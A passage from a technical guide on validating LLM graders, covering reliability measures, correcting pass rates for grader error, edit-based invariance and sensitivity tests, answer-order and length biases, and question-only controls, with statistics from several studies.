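Unlike Zhu, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, vary the prompt. They gave seven graders four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with some words replaced by synonyms. They then fitted a model from item response theory, a branch of educational testing that estimates people's ability and the properties of test questions together. In their version, outputs take the place of people and prompt versions take the place of questions. The probability that an output of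 quality θ gets a score of k or more is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ))),

where βₖ is the quality at which such a score becomes as likely as not, and α is how sharply the scores respond to quality. Each prompt version has its own α and β. From the fitted model they calculate

reliability = variance of estimated quality / (variance of estimated quality + average error variance).

Choi and colleagues accept values above 0.7 and read a lower value as a sign that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

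Zhu objects that this ratio also depends on how much the outputs vary in quality. Suppose a grader is equally precise on two sets of outputs, with an error variance of 0.2 on each. Its reliability is 0.80 on a set whose estimated quality has a variance of 0.8, but 0.50 on a more uniform set with a variance of 0.2.

The results of Choi and colleagues support the objection. All seven graders scored between 0.34 and 0.53 when judging whether replies in a set of conversations were understandable. The same graders scored between 0.70 and 0.73 on whether those replies were grounded in the given facts, also a two-way choice, and between 0.83 and 0.93 on the relevance of summaries. The low scores more likely arose because nearly all the replies were understandable, which left little variation to detect, than because all seven graders can judge relevance but not whether a sentence makes sense.

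Reliability also depends on the rating scale. For naturalness, GPT-4o's reliability was 0.57 on a three-point scale and 0.95 on a five-point one. Choi and colleagues suggest changing the scale when reliability is low. That is sensible advice, but if a different scale can raise reliability, low reliability is weak evidence that the model fundamentally lacks the capability. Their separate measure of how much the results shift between prompt versions comes closer to describing the grader. Neither measure shows whether the verdicts are correct.

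### Correcting an observed pass rate

Once the error rates are known, a researcher can use them to correct the grader's overall pass rate. The observed rate consists of correct acceptances and false ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Rearranging gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for graders:

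true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Across all 210 of Zhu's answers, 54.5% of the claims are present. At Haiku's error rates, the observed rate would be 0.545 × 0.999 + 0.455 × 0.104 = 0.592, nearly five points too high. Putting 0.592 into the correction gives 0.488 / 0.895 = 0.545, the true rate.

The observed rate can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that it is too high when the true rate is below (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity), and too low when the true rate is above that point. For a grader with 30% false accepts and 10% false rejects, the crossover is at 75%. Such a grader scores models below 75% too high and models above 75% too low, so the gap between them looks smaller than it is. Haiku's crossover is at 99%, so it overstates almost any score.

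When a grader misses most of what it should detect, its reported rate needs a far larger correction. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customer transactions, estimates its grader's sensitivity to defects at only 0.18 to 0.22. A reported defect rate of 10% would then mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. The range is wide partly because the study had to assume the grader's specificity instead of measuring it. A reported rate of zero would give no reassurance without labels showing that the grader can detect such defects.

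The corrected rate is less certain than the raw one, because the error rates are themselves estimates. Write P for the observed rate over n outputs, T for the corrected rate, Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of labelled items that are truly positive and truly negative. The variance of T is approximately

[P(1 − P)/n + (1 − T)² Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + T² Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

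Running the grader on more outputs shrinks only the first term. The denominator is the square of Youden's J, so a weak grader makes the whole fraction larger. In one of Fiedler's tests, J was close to zero and the corrected interval covered most of the range from 0 to 1.

Sometimes it is better to ignore the grader and use the labels directly. Suppose a researcher can collect 200 labels, splits them evenly between positive and negative items, and runs the grader on a very large number of outputs. If the true pass rate is near 50%, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 gives a 95% interval of about ±9 percentage points, while one with Haiku's error rates would give about ±3. Labelling 200 random outputs and reporting their pass rate gives ±7, which is more precise than using the weaker grader. These figures assume independent items, so grouped errors would widen the intervals.

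The analysis by Lee and colleagues implies that a grader with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on each before the correction can do better than the labels alone. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, was good enough. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

The labels do not have to be split evenly between present and absent claims. Nearly all of Haiku's errors are false accepts, so labels on absent claims narrow the interval most. Under Lee and colleagues' rule, the split would be about seven absent claims for each present one. The rule requires a small pilot sample to estimate the error rates, and here the false-reject rate comes from a single error.

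A newer method, prediction-powered inference, starts from the gold labels and uses the grader only to refine the estimate:

estimate = gold rate in the sample + λ × (grader's rate on all outputs − grader's rate in the sample).

The weight λ depends on how well the grader's verdicts follow the gold labels. If the grader is useless, λ falls to about zero and the estimate is just the gold rate. Fiedler found prediction-powered inference more dependable than the Rogan–Gladen correction. But Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the labelled outputs have a different true pass rate from the outputs being scored. The Rogan–Gladen correction does not, provided the grader's error rates are the same on both sets. Prediction-powered inference is therefore the better choice when the labels come from a random sample of the outputs under test, while the Rogan–Gladen correction suits labels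 collected earlier on another set.

A confidence interval for the corrected rate should account for how the data are grouped. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects for the errors of a grader that marked 65,704 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers as similar or not. On a labelled set, the grader recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs (its sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones (its specificity). To compute the interval, the researchers resampled whole papers instead of pairs, and drew a new sensitivity and specificity in each of 10,000 rounds. The correction formula gives a negative rate whenever the observed rate is below the false-accept rate of 3.2%, so they replaced negative values with zero.

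Using the Rogan–Gladen correction with one set of error rates for several evaluated models assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rates on all of them. Fiedler shows that differences in these rates can reverse a comparison between models.

### When several verdicts are defensible

All these calculations treat the gold label as correct, but some items have no single correct verdict. Whether a comment is toxic can depend on who reads it, and two careful people may disagree about whether a long answer is more helpful than a short one. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when raters have to choose one label for such items.

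People and models may label borderline cases differently. Suppose that, of 100 comments, 10 are clearly toxic, 60 are clearly harmless, and 30 could reasonably be labelled either way. Human raters who must choose one label call all 30 harmless. One grader calls every comment harmless and agrees with the raters on 90 of them. Another labels all the clear cases correctly but calls the 30 borderline comments toxic, so it agrees on only 70. Ranking graders by agreement would favour the first, which misses every clearly toxic comment, over the second, whose labels are all defensible.

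Guerdan and colleagues ask raters to mark every label they consider reasonable, instead of forcing them to choose one. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, selecting a grader by its agreement with forced choices produced one that performed as much as 31% worse than the grader their method selected. The choice of method matters more for rating helpfulness or toxicity, where two answers are often defensible, than for checking whether an answer contains a particular claim, where they rarely are.

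An easy improvement is to add a "both are reasonable" option to the labelling form. In simulations from an earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), one rating per item with such an option led to as good a choice of grader as three ratings per item without it. Researchers can then report the grader's errors on the clear items separately. They should also give the pass rate as a range where the borderline items matter. In the invented example, the share of toxic comments is between 10% and 40%, and correcting for grader error cannot narrow that range.

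### Labels that surface form gives away

Even correct labels are a poor test if a grader can match them without judging what it is meant to judge. Chen and colleagues looked for this problem in five public label sets used to validate graders. They trained simple predictors on surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words, then measured how well the predictors reproduced the labels on items outside their training data. In four of the sets, each label marks the better of two answers, so random guessing would match about 50% of the labels. The table also gives agreement corrected for chance.

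| Label set | Accuracy on pairs | Corrected agreement, pairs | Corrected agreement, single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 62.4% | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| RM-Bench | 54.7% | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| HelpSteer2 (human ratings) | no pairs | no pairs | 0.07 |

Chen and colleagues argue that the leak shows only when the predictors see pairs, as graders usually do. But they compare accuracies of 55% to 67% with corrected agreement of 0.07 to 0.30, which are on different scales. When both are put on the corrected scale, two of the four sets leak less in pairs than in single answers. The leak is real but moderate in both forms. For comparison, the same predictors reached 99.6% accuracy on a set whose labels depended entirely on how each text was generated.

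Attempts to remove a surface cue can reverse it. RewardBench tried to keep the preferred answers from being longer than the rejected ones. As a result, a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time.

A leak of this size doesn't explain 90% agreement with the labels, but a grader with 65% agreement may be relying only on surface form. The predictors also had an advantage because they were trained on each set's own labels. In the two cases where Chen and colleagues could test a predictor on a different set, its corrected agreement was only 0.11 and 0.16. A general-purpose grader that has never seen a set's labels would find it harder to exploit that set's quirks. In MT-Bench, people may also have preferred answers of a certain length, which would make length part of what the labels measure.

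Researchers can guard against leaks by hiding from annotators which model or condition produced each output, and by reporting how a surface-only rule performs on the same labels. As a rough example, the number of sentences in an answer in Zhu's data correlates at 0.63 with its gold mark, because answers with more of the claims tend to be longer. Haiku's marks correlate with the gold marks at 0.92, so counting sentences could not have produced its result. Researchers can test this more directly by editing answers to change the construct but not the length or style.

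## Testing the grader with edits that should and should not change its verdict

Labels on a fixed set of outputs show how often a grader is right, but not which features of an output its verdicts depend on. To find out, a researcher can change one thing in an output and run the grader again. The test needs both edits that should change the verdict and edits that should not. If the grader is meant to measure factual accuracy, replacing a correct date with a wrong one should change its verdict, but turning a paragraph into bullet points should not.

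Whether an edit should change the verdict depends on what the grader is meant to measure. Making a sentence more formal changes its tone but not its accuracy. Swapping "some" for "all" can make a claim false, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave its claims unchanged, so the size of an edit doesn't show whether the verdict should change.

### Invariance and sensitivity

Chen and colleagues summarise the results of such a test as two probabilities. Write J(x) for the grader's verdict on an output x, and T(x) for the same output after an edit. Then

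invariance S = probability that J(T(x)) = J(x), over edits that preserve the construct

sensitivity R = probability that J(T(x)) ≠ J(x), over edits that change the construct.

A report should give S and R separately, because combining them into one score hides how a grader fails. A perfect grader has S = 1 and R = 1. A grader that gives every output the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, and one that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both of these average 0.5, although neither responds to the construct. Graders with (S, R) of (0.95, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.95) both average 0.65, but the first misses most real changes and the second reacts to most irrelevant ones. Youden's J, here S + R − 1, gives the two useless graders a zero, but it gives these two the same score, 0.30.

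R counts any change of verdict, including one in the wrong direction. On a scale with more than two grades, researchers should also check that the grade moved the right way.

S and R depend on how large a change it takes to alter the verdict. Suppose a grader scores overclaiming from 0 to 10, and an edit raises a sentence's score from 3 to 5. The verdict changes if the cut-off for overclaiming is 4, but not if it is 8. An extreme cut-off turns any grader into the always-same grader. Two graders at their default settings may therefore differ only in their cut-offs.

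To make the comparison fairer, Chen and colleagues ask each grader for a numerical score, apply the cut-off themselves, and compare R at cut-offs that keep S at 0.90 or above. This matches the graders' S values only approximately, because a grader that uses few distinct scores gives few possible cut-offs. S ranged from 0.906 to 0.979, and the two graders at 0.979 also had the lowest sensitivity.

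### Overclaiming in scientific sentences

Chen and colleagues tested how well seven graders in four domains judge whether a sentence claims more than its evidence supports. The averages quoted earlier (S = 0.945, R = 0.319) mean that the graders kept their verdicts after about two-thirds of the edits that should have changed them. The most sensitive grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.561.

The edits that should have changed the verdict were either scope edits or strength edits. In the sentence "The drug may reduce pain in older adults", a scope edit would make the claim cover more cases ("in all adults"), and a strength edit would make it more definite about the same cases ("reduces" instead of "may reduce").

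| Edit | Kind | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring field | Scope | 44.5% |
| Remove the conditions of the observation | Strength | 37.9% |
| Restate one observation as a general fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier ("substantially") | Strength | 23.5% |
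| Remove a hedge ("may") | Strength | 21.0% |
| Reorder the clauses | Should not change | 8.4% |
| Use a more formal register | Should not change | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | Should not change | 2.9% |

The graders' average sensitivity was 0.383 to scope edits and 0.262 to strength edits, a gap of 0.121 (95% interval 0.052 to 0.189). All seven graders were more sensitive to scope, though for one the difference was only 0.003. The size of the edits does not explain the gap, because the median change in length was about 5% in both groups.

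The gap is probably real, but it is much smaller than the 0.33 Chen and colleagues predicted. The two groups also overlap, since removing conditions, a strength edit, changed more verdicts than two of the four scope edits. A different grouping, which Chen and colleagues tried after seeing the results, explained 50% of the variation between edit types, compared with 40% for scope and strength. They also write in their abstract that scope and strength respond in opposite ways to prompts for accuracy, but they did not run that experiment. The rates for single edits are more useful for validating a grader than the two averages, because a grader that catches an unjustified "all" may still miss a deleted "may".

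### How far the result carries over

Chen and colleagues edited only scientific sentences, did not report the four domains separately, and used no frontier models as graders. Their results do not show whether graders are equally insensitive to strength when judging other constructs, but studies of such constructs suggest that sensitivity varies widely.

A grader can be nearly perfect where correctness is easy to check. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) gave three graders pairs of short programs, after running each program on every permitted input. All three graders called all 96 pairs of equivalent but differently written programs ties. When one program was faulty, gpt-oss-120b always picked the correct one, and Qwen3.8 picked it about 96% of the time. The programs came from only eight simple templates, so the result is weak evidence about large codebases.

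Graders are less sensitive to an edit when they have to work out what it implies. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) took descriptions of published machine learning experiments and introduced one flaw into each, typically by changing 2% of the text. Graders saw the original and the flawed version together and were asked to pick the sounder one. Claude Opus 5 picked the original in both presentation orders for 77.9% of 1,858 pairs, where guessing would give 25%. Human reviewers judged about 86% of the pairs to be valid, so some of the errors come from invalid pairs. The study also removed pairs that other models found easy, which would lower the score. However, seeing both versions draws attention to the difference, and a grader that marks one description at a time doesn't have that help.

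*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested safety graders by rewriting responses so that the correct verdict was reversed. Four graders gave the new correct verdict 50% of the time on one benchmark and 63% on another. These figures are rough because each test used only about ten responses, but they give no reason to assume that safety graders are sensitive to such edits.

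A value of R from one construct is therefore no substitute for measuring it on another.

### Comparing identical answers

The simplest test of invariance uses no edit. The researcher gives the grader the same answer twice, as if it were two different answers, and allows a tie. Because the answers are identical, any preference is an artefact.

Usami and colleagues ran this test on 102 items from RewardBench 2, a benchmark that labels some answers as better than others. They also gave the grader each better answer alongside a worse one of similar length, in both orders. In a neutral prompt, they asked the grader which answer was better and allowed a tie if the two were about equal. In a strict prompt, they told it to choose an answer only if that answer had a material advantage, and otherwise to declare a tie.

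| Grader | Prompt | Preferences between identical answers | Better answer chosen | Lower 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82.4% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 58.8% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 87.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79.4% | 74.5% |

Usami and colleagues measured how often a grader chooses the better answer, which they call utility, and required the lower bound on that rate to be at least 75%. Both graders met this requirement with the neutral prompt and missed it with the strict one, though Qwen3.6 missed it by only half a percentage point. The duplicate test could not have revealed these failures, because a grader that always declares a tie gets a perfect score on it.

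The strict prompt raised Qwen2.5's ties from 1 to 67 out of 204 comparisons and reduced its wrong choices from 35 to 16. Someone who would rather have no verdict than a wrong one might prefer the strict prompt for that model. With Qwen3.6, it increased both ties and wrong choices.

A result of 0 out of 102 can occur even when the true rate is above zero. At a rate of 2.9%, there is a 5% chance of seeing no preferences in 102 independent trials. Ruling out a rate of 5% or more takes at least 59 trials with no preferences, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. When gpt-oss-120b graded the same items with the neutral prompt, it preferred one of two identical answers twice. The upper bound on its rate was 6.0%, above the 5% limit that Usami and colleagues had set, although its true rate may well be lower.

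The choice of test inputs also affects the result. In an earlier experiment, Llama-3.1-8B showed a preference in 80 of 120 comparisons of identical answers, or 67%. It did so in all 40 comparisons of empty answers and all 40 comparisons of answers containing only spaces, but in none of the 40 comparisons of real text. Each blank condition repeated a single prompt 40 times, so the 80 failures amount to two observations. They show that the pipeline should reject blank answers before grading, but they are not evidence of a general bias.

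Identical answers are easy to recognise, so declaring a tie between them is weak evidence of invariance. Qwen2.5-14B declared a tie on all 40 duplicates of real text. It also compared 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, judging each pair in both orders, and chose a winner in nearly every comparison. In 32 pairs, the answer in the same position won both times, which indicates an effect of order. In 27, the same answer won both times, so the grader was responding to something in the wording. In the remaining pair, it declared a tie in one order only.

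### Answer order, length and formatting

A grader can change its verdict even when nothing has changed. In the tests by Dev and colleagues, graders gave student essays the expected score only 35% to 53% of the time after changes to blank lines, spacing or indentation. This looks like a large effect of layout, but with unchanged essays the figure was only 38%. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, correct for this by subtracting a baseline:

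excess = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change when the original is graded again.

They call the excess a bias only when its 95% interval lies entirely above 5 percentage points. *JudgeSense* (2026) applies the same principle to changes in the instructions. Across 25 graders, rewording the request reduced agreement on all four tasks, compared with each grader's agreement with itself.

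*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) has the largest set of figures on answer order, covering 21 graders tested in March and April 2026. The table shows five of those graders. MT-Bench consists of open-ended conversations, and JudgeBench of questions with objectively correct answers. The lean is how far the first position's win rate was from 50%.

| Grader | Repeat reliability, MT-Bench | Lean, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Same, JudgeBench |
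|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.8 points | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.4 points | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 8.3 points | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 2.0 points | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 19.2 points | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable grader in the audit, but it also had the strongest preference for one answer position. MiniMax M2.7 had almost no overall preference, yet swapping the answers changed its verdicts nearly as often as Qwen's. Its changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out. Some were probably random, since it was among the least repeatable graders. A small overall preference is therefore not enough to show that order doesn't matter.

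Newer graders do better on ordinary comparisons. Lukassen and colleagues report that swapping the answers hardly affected five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The order matters more when the difference between the answers is subtle. On the tampered experiments, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single comparisons, but it was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs. A pair judged correctly in only one order counts half towards the first figure and nothing towards the second, so the verdict changed, because of the order or by chance, in about 2 × (66 − 43) = 46% of pairs. The same model changed 2% to 4% of its verdicts in the audit by Norman and colleagues. This difference is partly due to how Ebadian and colleagues selected difficult pairs.

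Reasoning before answering does not always remove order effects. Ebadian and colleagues found large order effects even with reasoning models. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) describes reasoning models as "almost immune" to order, but it tested multiple-choice and multi-document questions, not grading. The effect also varies with the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a lean of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but on SummEval, the summary benchmark, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs where Haiku's verdict depended on the order, and in 794 of them Haiku chose whichever summary came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 such pairs.

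Length is harder to isolate, because a longer answer may also be a better one. Norman and colleagues correlated the difference in length between two answers with the grader's verdict and got values below 0.011 for all 21 graders. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, instead compared answers with the same content, one of them lengthened with authoritative-sounding clauses. GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 100% of these pairs, although its correlation in Norman and colleagues' audit was 0.010.

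Several things could explain the difference. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini penalises obvious filler, so its responses to different kinds of extra text may cancel out in ordinary pairs. Norman and colleagues used only one rubric, and they warn against concluding that length bias has disappeared. Their measure may also be insensitive. The check for label leakage showed that surface features alone predict the human votes on MT-Bench well above chance. If length is one of those features, graders that mostly agree with the votes should show some correlation with it.

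Xu and colleagues prove that comparisons between ordinary answers can't separate quality from length bias. Let θ be an answer's quality, let x be 1 for an elaborated answer and 0 for a terse one, and let c be the grader's bias towards elaboration. The verdicts depend only on each answer's total appeal, θ + cx. For any number d,

(θ + dx) + (c − d)x = θ + cx.

A less biased grader would therefore give exactly the same verdicts if the elaborated answers really were better. More comparisons of the same kind can't tell these cases apart. We can separate them by writing the same content at both lengths, so that θ is equal in the two versions. Xu and colleagues tested fifteen graders and found a strong bias towards elaboration in several cheap models and none in frontier ones.

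The effect of formatting also varies between studies. GPT-4o-mini chose the answer with headings and other markup in 100% of pairs with equal content, but formatting changed only 2.9% of verdicts in the study by Chen and colleagues.

These improvements may not extend to the cheaper models that are starting to replace graders that write text. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, most of them language models adapted to return a probability for each option. They were more consistent than the 2026 language models and 37 times cheaper, but all eight changed verdicts when the order of the answers was swapped. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

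### Building a small edit set

The written definition of the construct is the starting point for choosing edits. For each boundary in the definition, one edit should cross it and another should change the text without crossing it. In the travel-planning study, for example, the corrected construct is whether an agent asserts a wrong value as its own view. One possible output is "The booking record lists Lisbon, but we are going to Barcelona", where Barcelona is correct.

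| Edited output | Correct response |
|---|---|
| "We are going to Lisbon, as the booking record says" | Change the verdict |
| "We are going to Barcelona" | Keep it |
| "The advisor's notes list Lisbon, but we are going to Barcelona" | Keep it |
| The original sentence as a bullet point | Keep it |

A grader that followed the study's original prompt would fail the first two rows. It would count both the original and the first edit as contradictions, and it would clear the second edit only because the report of the error had been removed. Testing the grader with these few edits would have exposed the fault before the experiment began.

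As with a labelled sample, the originals should come from the outputs that the grader will score in use. An edit meant to change the grader's verdict must change which verdict is correct. If the only verdicts are "overclaims" and "does not", slightly exaggerating a sentence that already overclaims tests nothing. Surface changes, such as padding, should appear in the better answer in some pairs and in the worse one in others. If only the worse answers are padded, the test will miss a grader that penalises padding.

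A program can make some of the edits. *BabelJudge* (2026) changes numbers, removes names, drops final sentences, shuffles sentences and repeats text. The repetition makes an answer longer but worse. A language model can draft other edits, but it should come from a different developer than the grader.

People should then decide whether each edit changes the correct verdict, unless a program can check this, as it can for the short pieces of code. When Chen and colleagues used a language model for this decision in an early version, it rejected all 12 strength edits, each time identifying the change but classifying it as unimportant. Filtering the set this way would have removed the edits that graders miss. Human review also catches badly made edits. Dev and colleagues had to correct 14 of 16 transcripts in which a model was supposed to have inserted a violation.

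Chen and colleagues' procedure for checking edits is a good model. Three annotators independently compared 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence was edited or what kind of edit it was. They identified which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence supported, and quoted the words responsible. The researchers kept an edit if the majority judgment matched its intended effect. They removed a whole type of edit if the annotators' average pairwise agreement on it was below 0.75.

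Overall agreement was 0.852, but it fell below the threshold for both types of edit meant to lengthen a sentence without changing its claim. One reason was that the model padded sentences with phrases such as "as is often observed", which add a claim. The S of 0.945 therefore covers formatting, register and clause order, but not length.

Every original should be graded twice and every edited version once, with the answers shown in both orders if the grader compares them. If the grader gives a numerical score, the cut-off should come from a separate set of edits, because a cut-off picked to reach a given S on the test set will make S look too high. With 100 edits of each kind, all from different outputs, the 95% interval is about ±10 percentage points for an R near 0.5 and ±4 for an S near 0.95. If several edits share an original, the interval should be calculated by resampling originals together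 with all their edits.

A test report should give S and R for each type of edit as well as overall, because a grader with good overall figures can still have a serious weakness. It should also give the number of edits that the annotators rejected and how often the verdict changed when the input was repeated unchanged. In a larger study of 485 items, Usami and colleagues found that one grader met their requirements under both prompts. Yet on items about following precise instructions, it chose the better answer only 38% of the time under the strict prompt.

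## Running a question-only control

When an evaluation uses a language model to answer questions from evidence, the model's accuracy should depend on that evidence. But the model may have learned the answer in training, guessed it from the answer options or inferred it from the wording of the question. A question-only control measures how well the model does in these ways. The researcher asks the same questions with the same options but leaves out the evidence, then compares the model's accuracy with and without it.

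The control predates the language models now used as evaluators. In 2017, Goyal and colleagues showed that systems for answering questions about images could often do well by exploiting regularities in the questions. In 2018, Kaushik and Lipton found that systems could answer many reading-comprehension questions without the passage. Those systems had learned the regularities from each dataset's training examples. A large language model also has general knowledge, so it can score well on a dataset it has never seen, even without the evidence.

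### From answer options to full evidence

One control shows how much an answerer can do without the evidence, but not how it does it. Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Answering Without Arriving*, used a ladder of conditions to find out. They studied embodied question answering, in which an agent moves through a building and then answers questions about what it saw. The agent searches a simulated house for a target object, and 800 multiple-choice questions ask about things visible along a reference route to it. The same small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, answered them with different amounts of information:

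| What the answerer had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random guessing) | 33.0% |
| Options only | 39.0% |
| Question and options | Not run |
| Question, options and the name of the target's room | 45.4% |
| Question, options and images from the agent's own search | 45.5% |
| Question, options and stored images chosen for that question | 58.5% |
| Question, options and the chosen images from a replay of the route | 57.4% |

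Given only the options, the answerer scored six points above guessing, so some correct options stand out even without the question. The room name is a non-privileged input, meaning the answerer could have it without the evidence under test. Garg and colleagues call the condition that includes it "blind", but point out that the room name makes it different from a pure question-only control.

Using its own search, the agent never reached its target in 200 attempts and travelled about a metre on average. It still answered 45.5% of the questions correctly, which someone looking only at accuracy might have taken for moderate success.

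The near tie with the blind condition does not show that the agent's images were useless, because large differences between question types cancel out in the totals. On questions about whether an object was present, the blind condition scored 57.5% and the agent 40.7%. On questions about whether an object had gone from view, the blind condition scored 36.3% and the agent 61.8%. The agent's prompt also left out the room name, so the images were not the only difference between the conditions.

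The prompt for the stored images left it out too, so subtracting 45.4% from 58.5% doesn't isolate what the images added. A control should differ from the evidence condition only in the evidence. When asked which room an object was in, the model scored 65.0% with the room name and 66.2% with the images. Without the name, the control would probably have scored lower, and the images would have looked more useful.

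Each type of question also needs its own chance level. With only the options shown, accuracy was 60.3% on the 73 questions about which of two objects the robot saw first, and Garg and colleagues treat this as a warning sign. But the sample question of this type has only two options, "before" and "after". If all 73 do, guessing gives 50%, and a score of 60.3% could be luck.

A question-only control can't detect leaks that come with the evidence. One type of question asks how many rooms the robot entered. The model scored 28.4% in the blind condition and 67.2% with the stored images, an apparent gain of almost 39 points. But the number of images equalled the number of rooms in 69 of the 116 questions, so counting the images would be enough to score 59.5%. Giving every question the same number of images would remove this clue.

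The supplied evidence can also be incomplete. If an object had gone out of view by the end of the route, the stored images could all come from moments when it was still visible. Accuracy on questions about such objects was only 40.2% with the stored images. A small gain from adding evidence can therefore result from poor selection of that evidence.

### Evidence gain and normalised gain

Write A₁ for the accuracy with the evidence and A₀ for the accuracy in the matching control. Then

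evidence gain = A₁ − A₀

normalised gain = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Suppose an answerer goes through the same 200 items with and without the evidence:

| | Right without evidence | Wrong without evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with evidence | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Wrong with evidence | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Accuracy is 70% with the evidence and 50% without it, so the evidence gain is 20 percentage points. Only the 60 items whose result changed contribute to it. With b items right only with the evidence, c right only without it, and n items in total, the standard error of the gain is

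√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(60 − 40²/200) / 200 = 0.036.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, or about 7 points, so it runs from 13 to 27. Treating the two conditions as unrelated samples would widen the margin to about 9 points, because it ignores that the same items tend to be easy or hard in both. If several items share a document, the researcher should resample whole documents instead of using this formula.

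The gain is a net figure. In the example, 50 answers changed from wrong to right when the evidence was added, and 10 changed from right to wrong. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gives an example of each kind of change. GPT-5-mini predicted how another model would answer a question about a passage. It did this with and without that model's explanation of its answer to a different question about the same passage. When asked who was thought to have killed Tugh Temür, the other model answered "El Temür". GPT-5-mini predicted this correctly without the explanation, but with it, wrongly predicted that the model would give no answer. On a question about an office that the passage never mentions, GPT-5-mini's prediction was wrong without the explanation and right with it.

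The gain doesn't show how the answerer reached the 90 answers that were right both times. It may have ignored the evidence, or used it to reach an answer it would have given anyway. *Mirage Probes* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, notes that a model's output alone doesn't reveal whether it relied on the image. Some of the 60 changes may also be due to chance if the answerer's output varies from run to run, and repeating each condition would show how many.

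The normalised gain is 0.20 / 0.50 = 40%, the share of the possible improvement achieved by adding the evidence. This measure makes tests with different baselines easier to compare. It also equals 1 − (1 − A₁)/(1 − A₀), or one minus the ratio of the two error rates. Here the evidence reduced the errors from 100 to 60.

This ratio becomes unstable when A₀ is close to 1. Suppose an easier test has 189 items right in both conditions, 5 right only with the evidence, 1 right only without it and 5 wrong in both. The errors fall from 10 to 6, so the normalised gain is again 40%, but its 95% interval is about −12% to 68%, compared with 27% to 51% in the first example. One more error with the evidence would lower the gain by 10 points. The ratio is undefined at A₀ = 1 and has no lower limit, since evidence that raises the errors from 10 to 30 gives −200%. A report should therefore always give A₁ and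 A₀ next to the ratio.

In *CrossPanel*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested models on 247 four-option questions about scientific figures, with and without the figure. Neither score describes the evidence on its own. They calculated uncertainty intervals by resampling whole source papers.

| Answerer | With figure | Without figure | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 67.3% | 34.5% | 32.8 (26.6 to 39.0) |
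| Qwen3.5-4B | 53.5% | 31.1% | 22.5 (16.7 to 28.1) |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 39.0% | 30.1% | 8.9 (3.4 to 14.4) |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 38.6% | 33.5% | 5.1 (−0.1 to 10.3) |

Every model saw the same figures, so the low gains come from models that read them poorly. A small gain is weak evidence against the material unless it came from a capable model.

The study also shows why the raw score is a poor guide. When Lu and colleagues put descriptive detail back into the answer options, Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy rose from 67.5% to 75.6% with the figure and from 34.4% to 41.8% without it. The gain from seeing the figure therefore hardly changed, from 33.1 to 33.8 percentage points.

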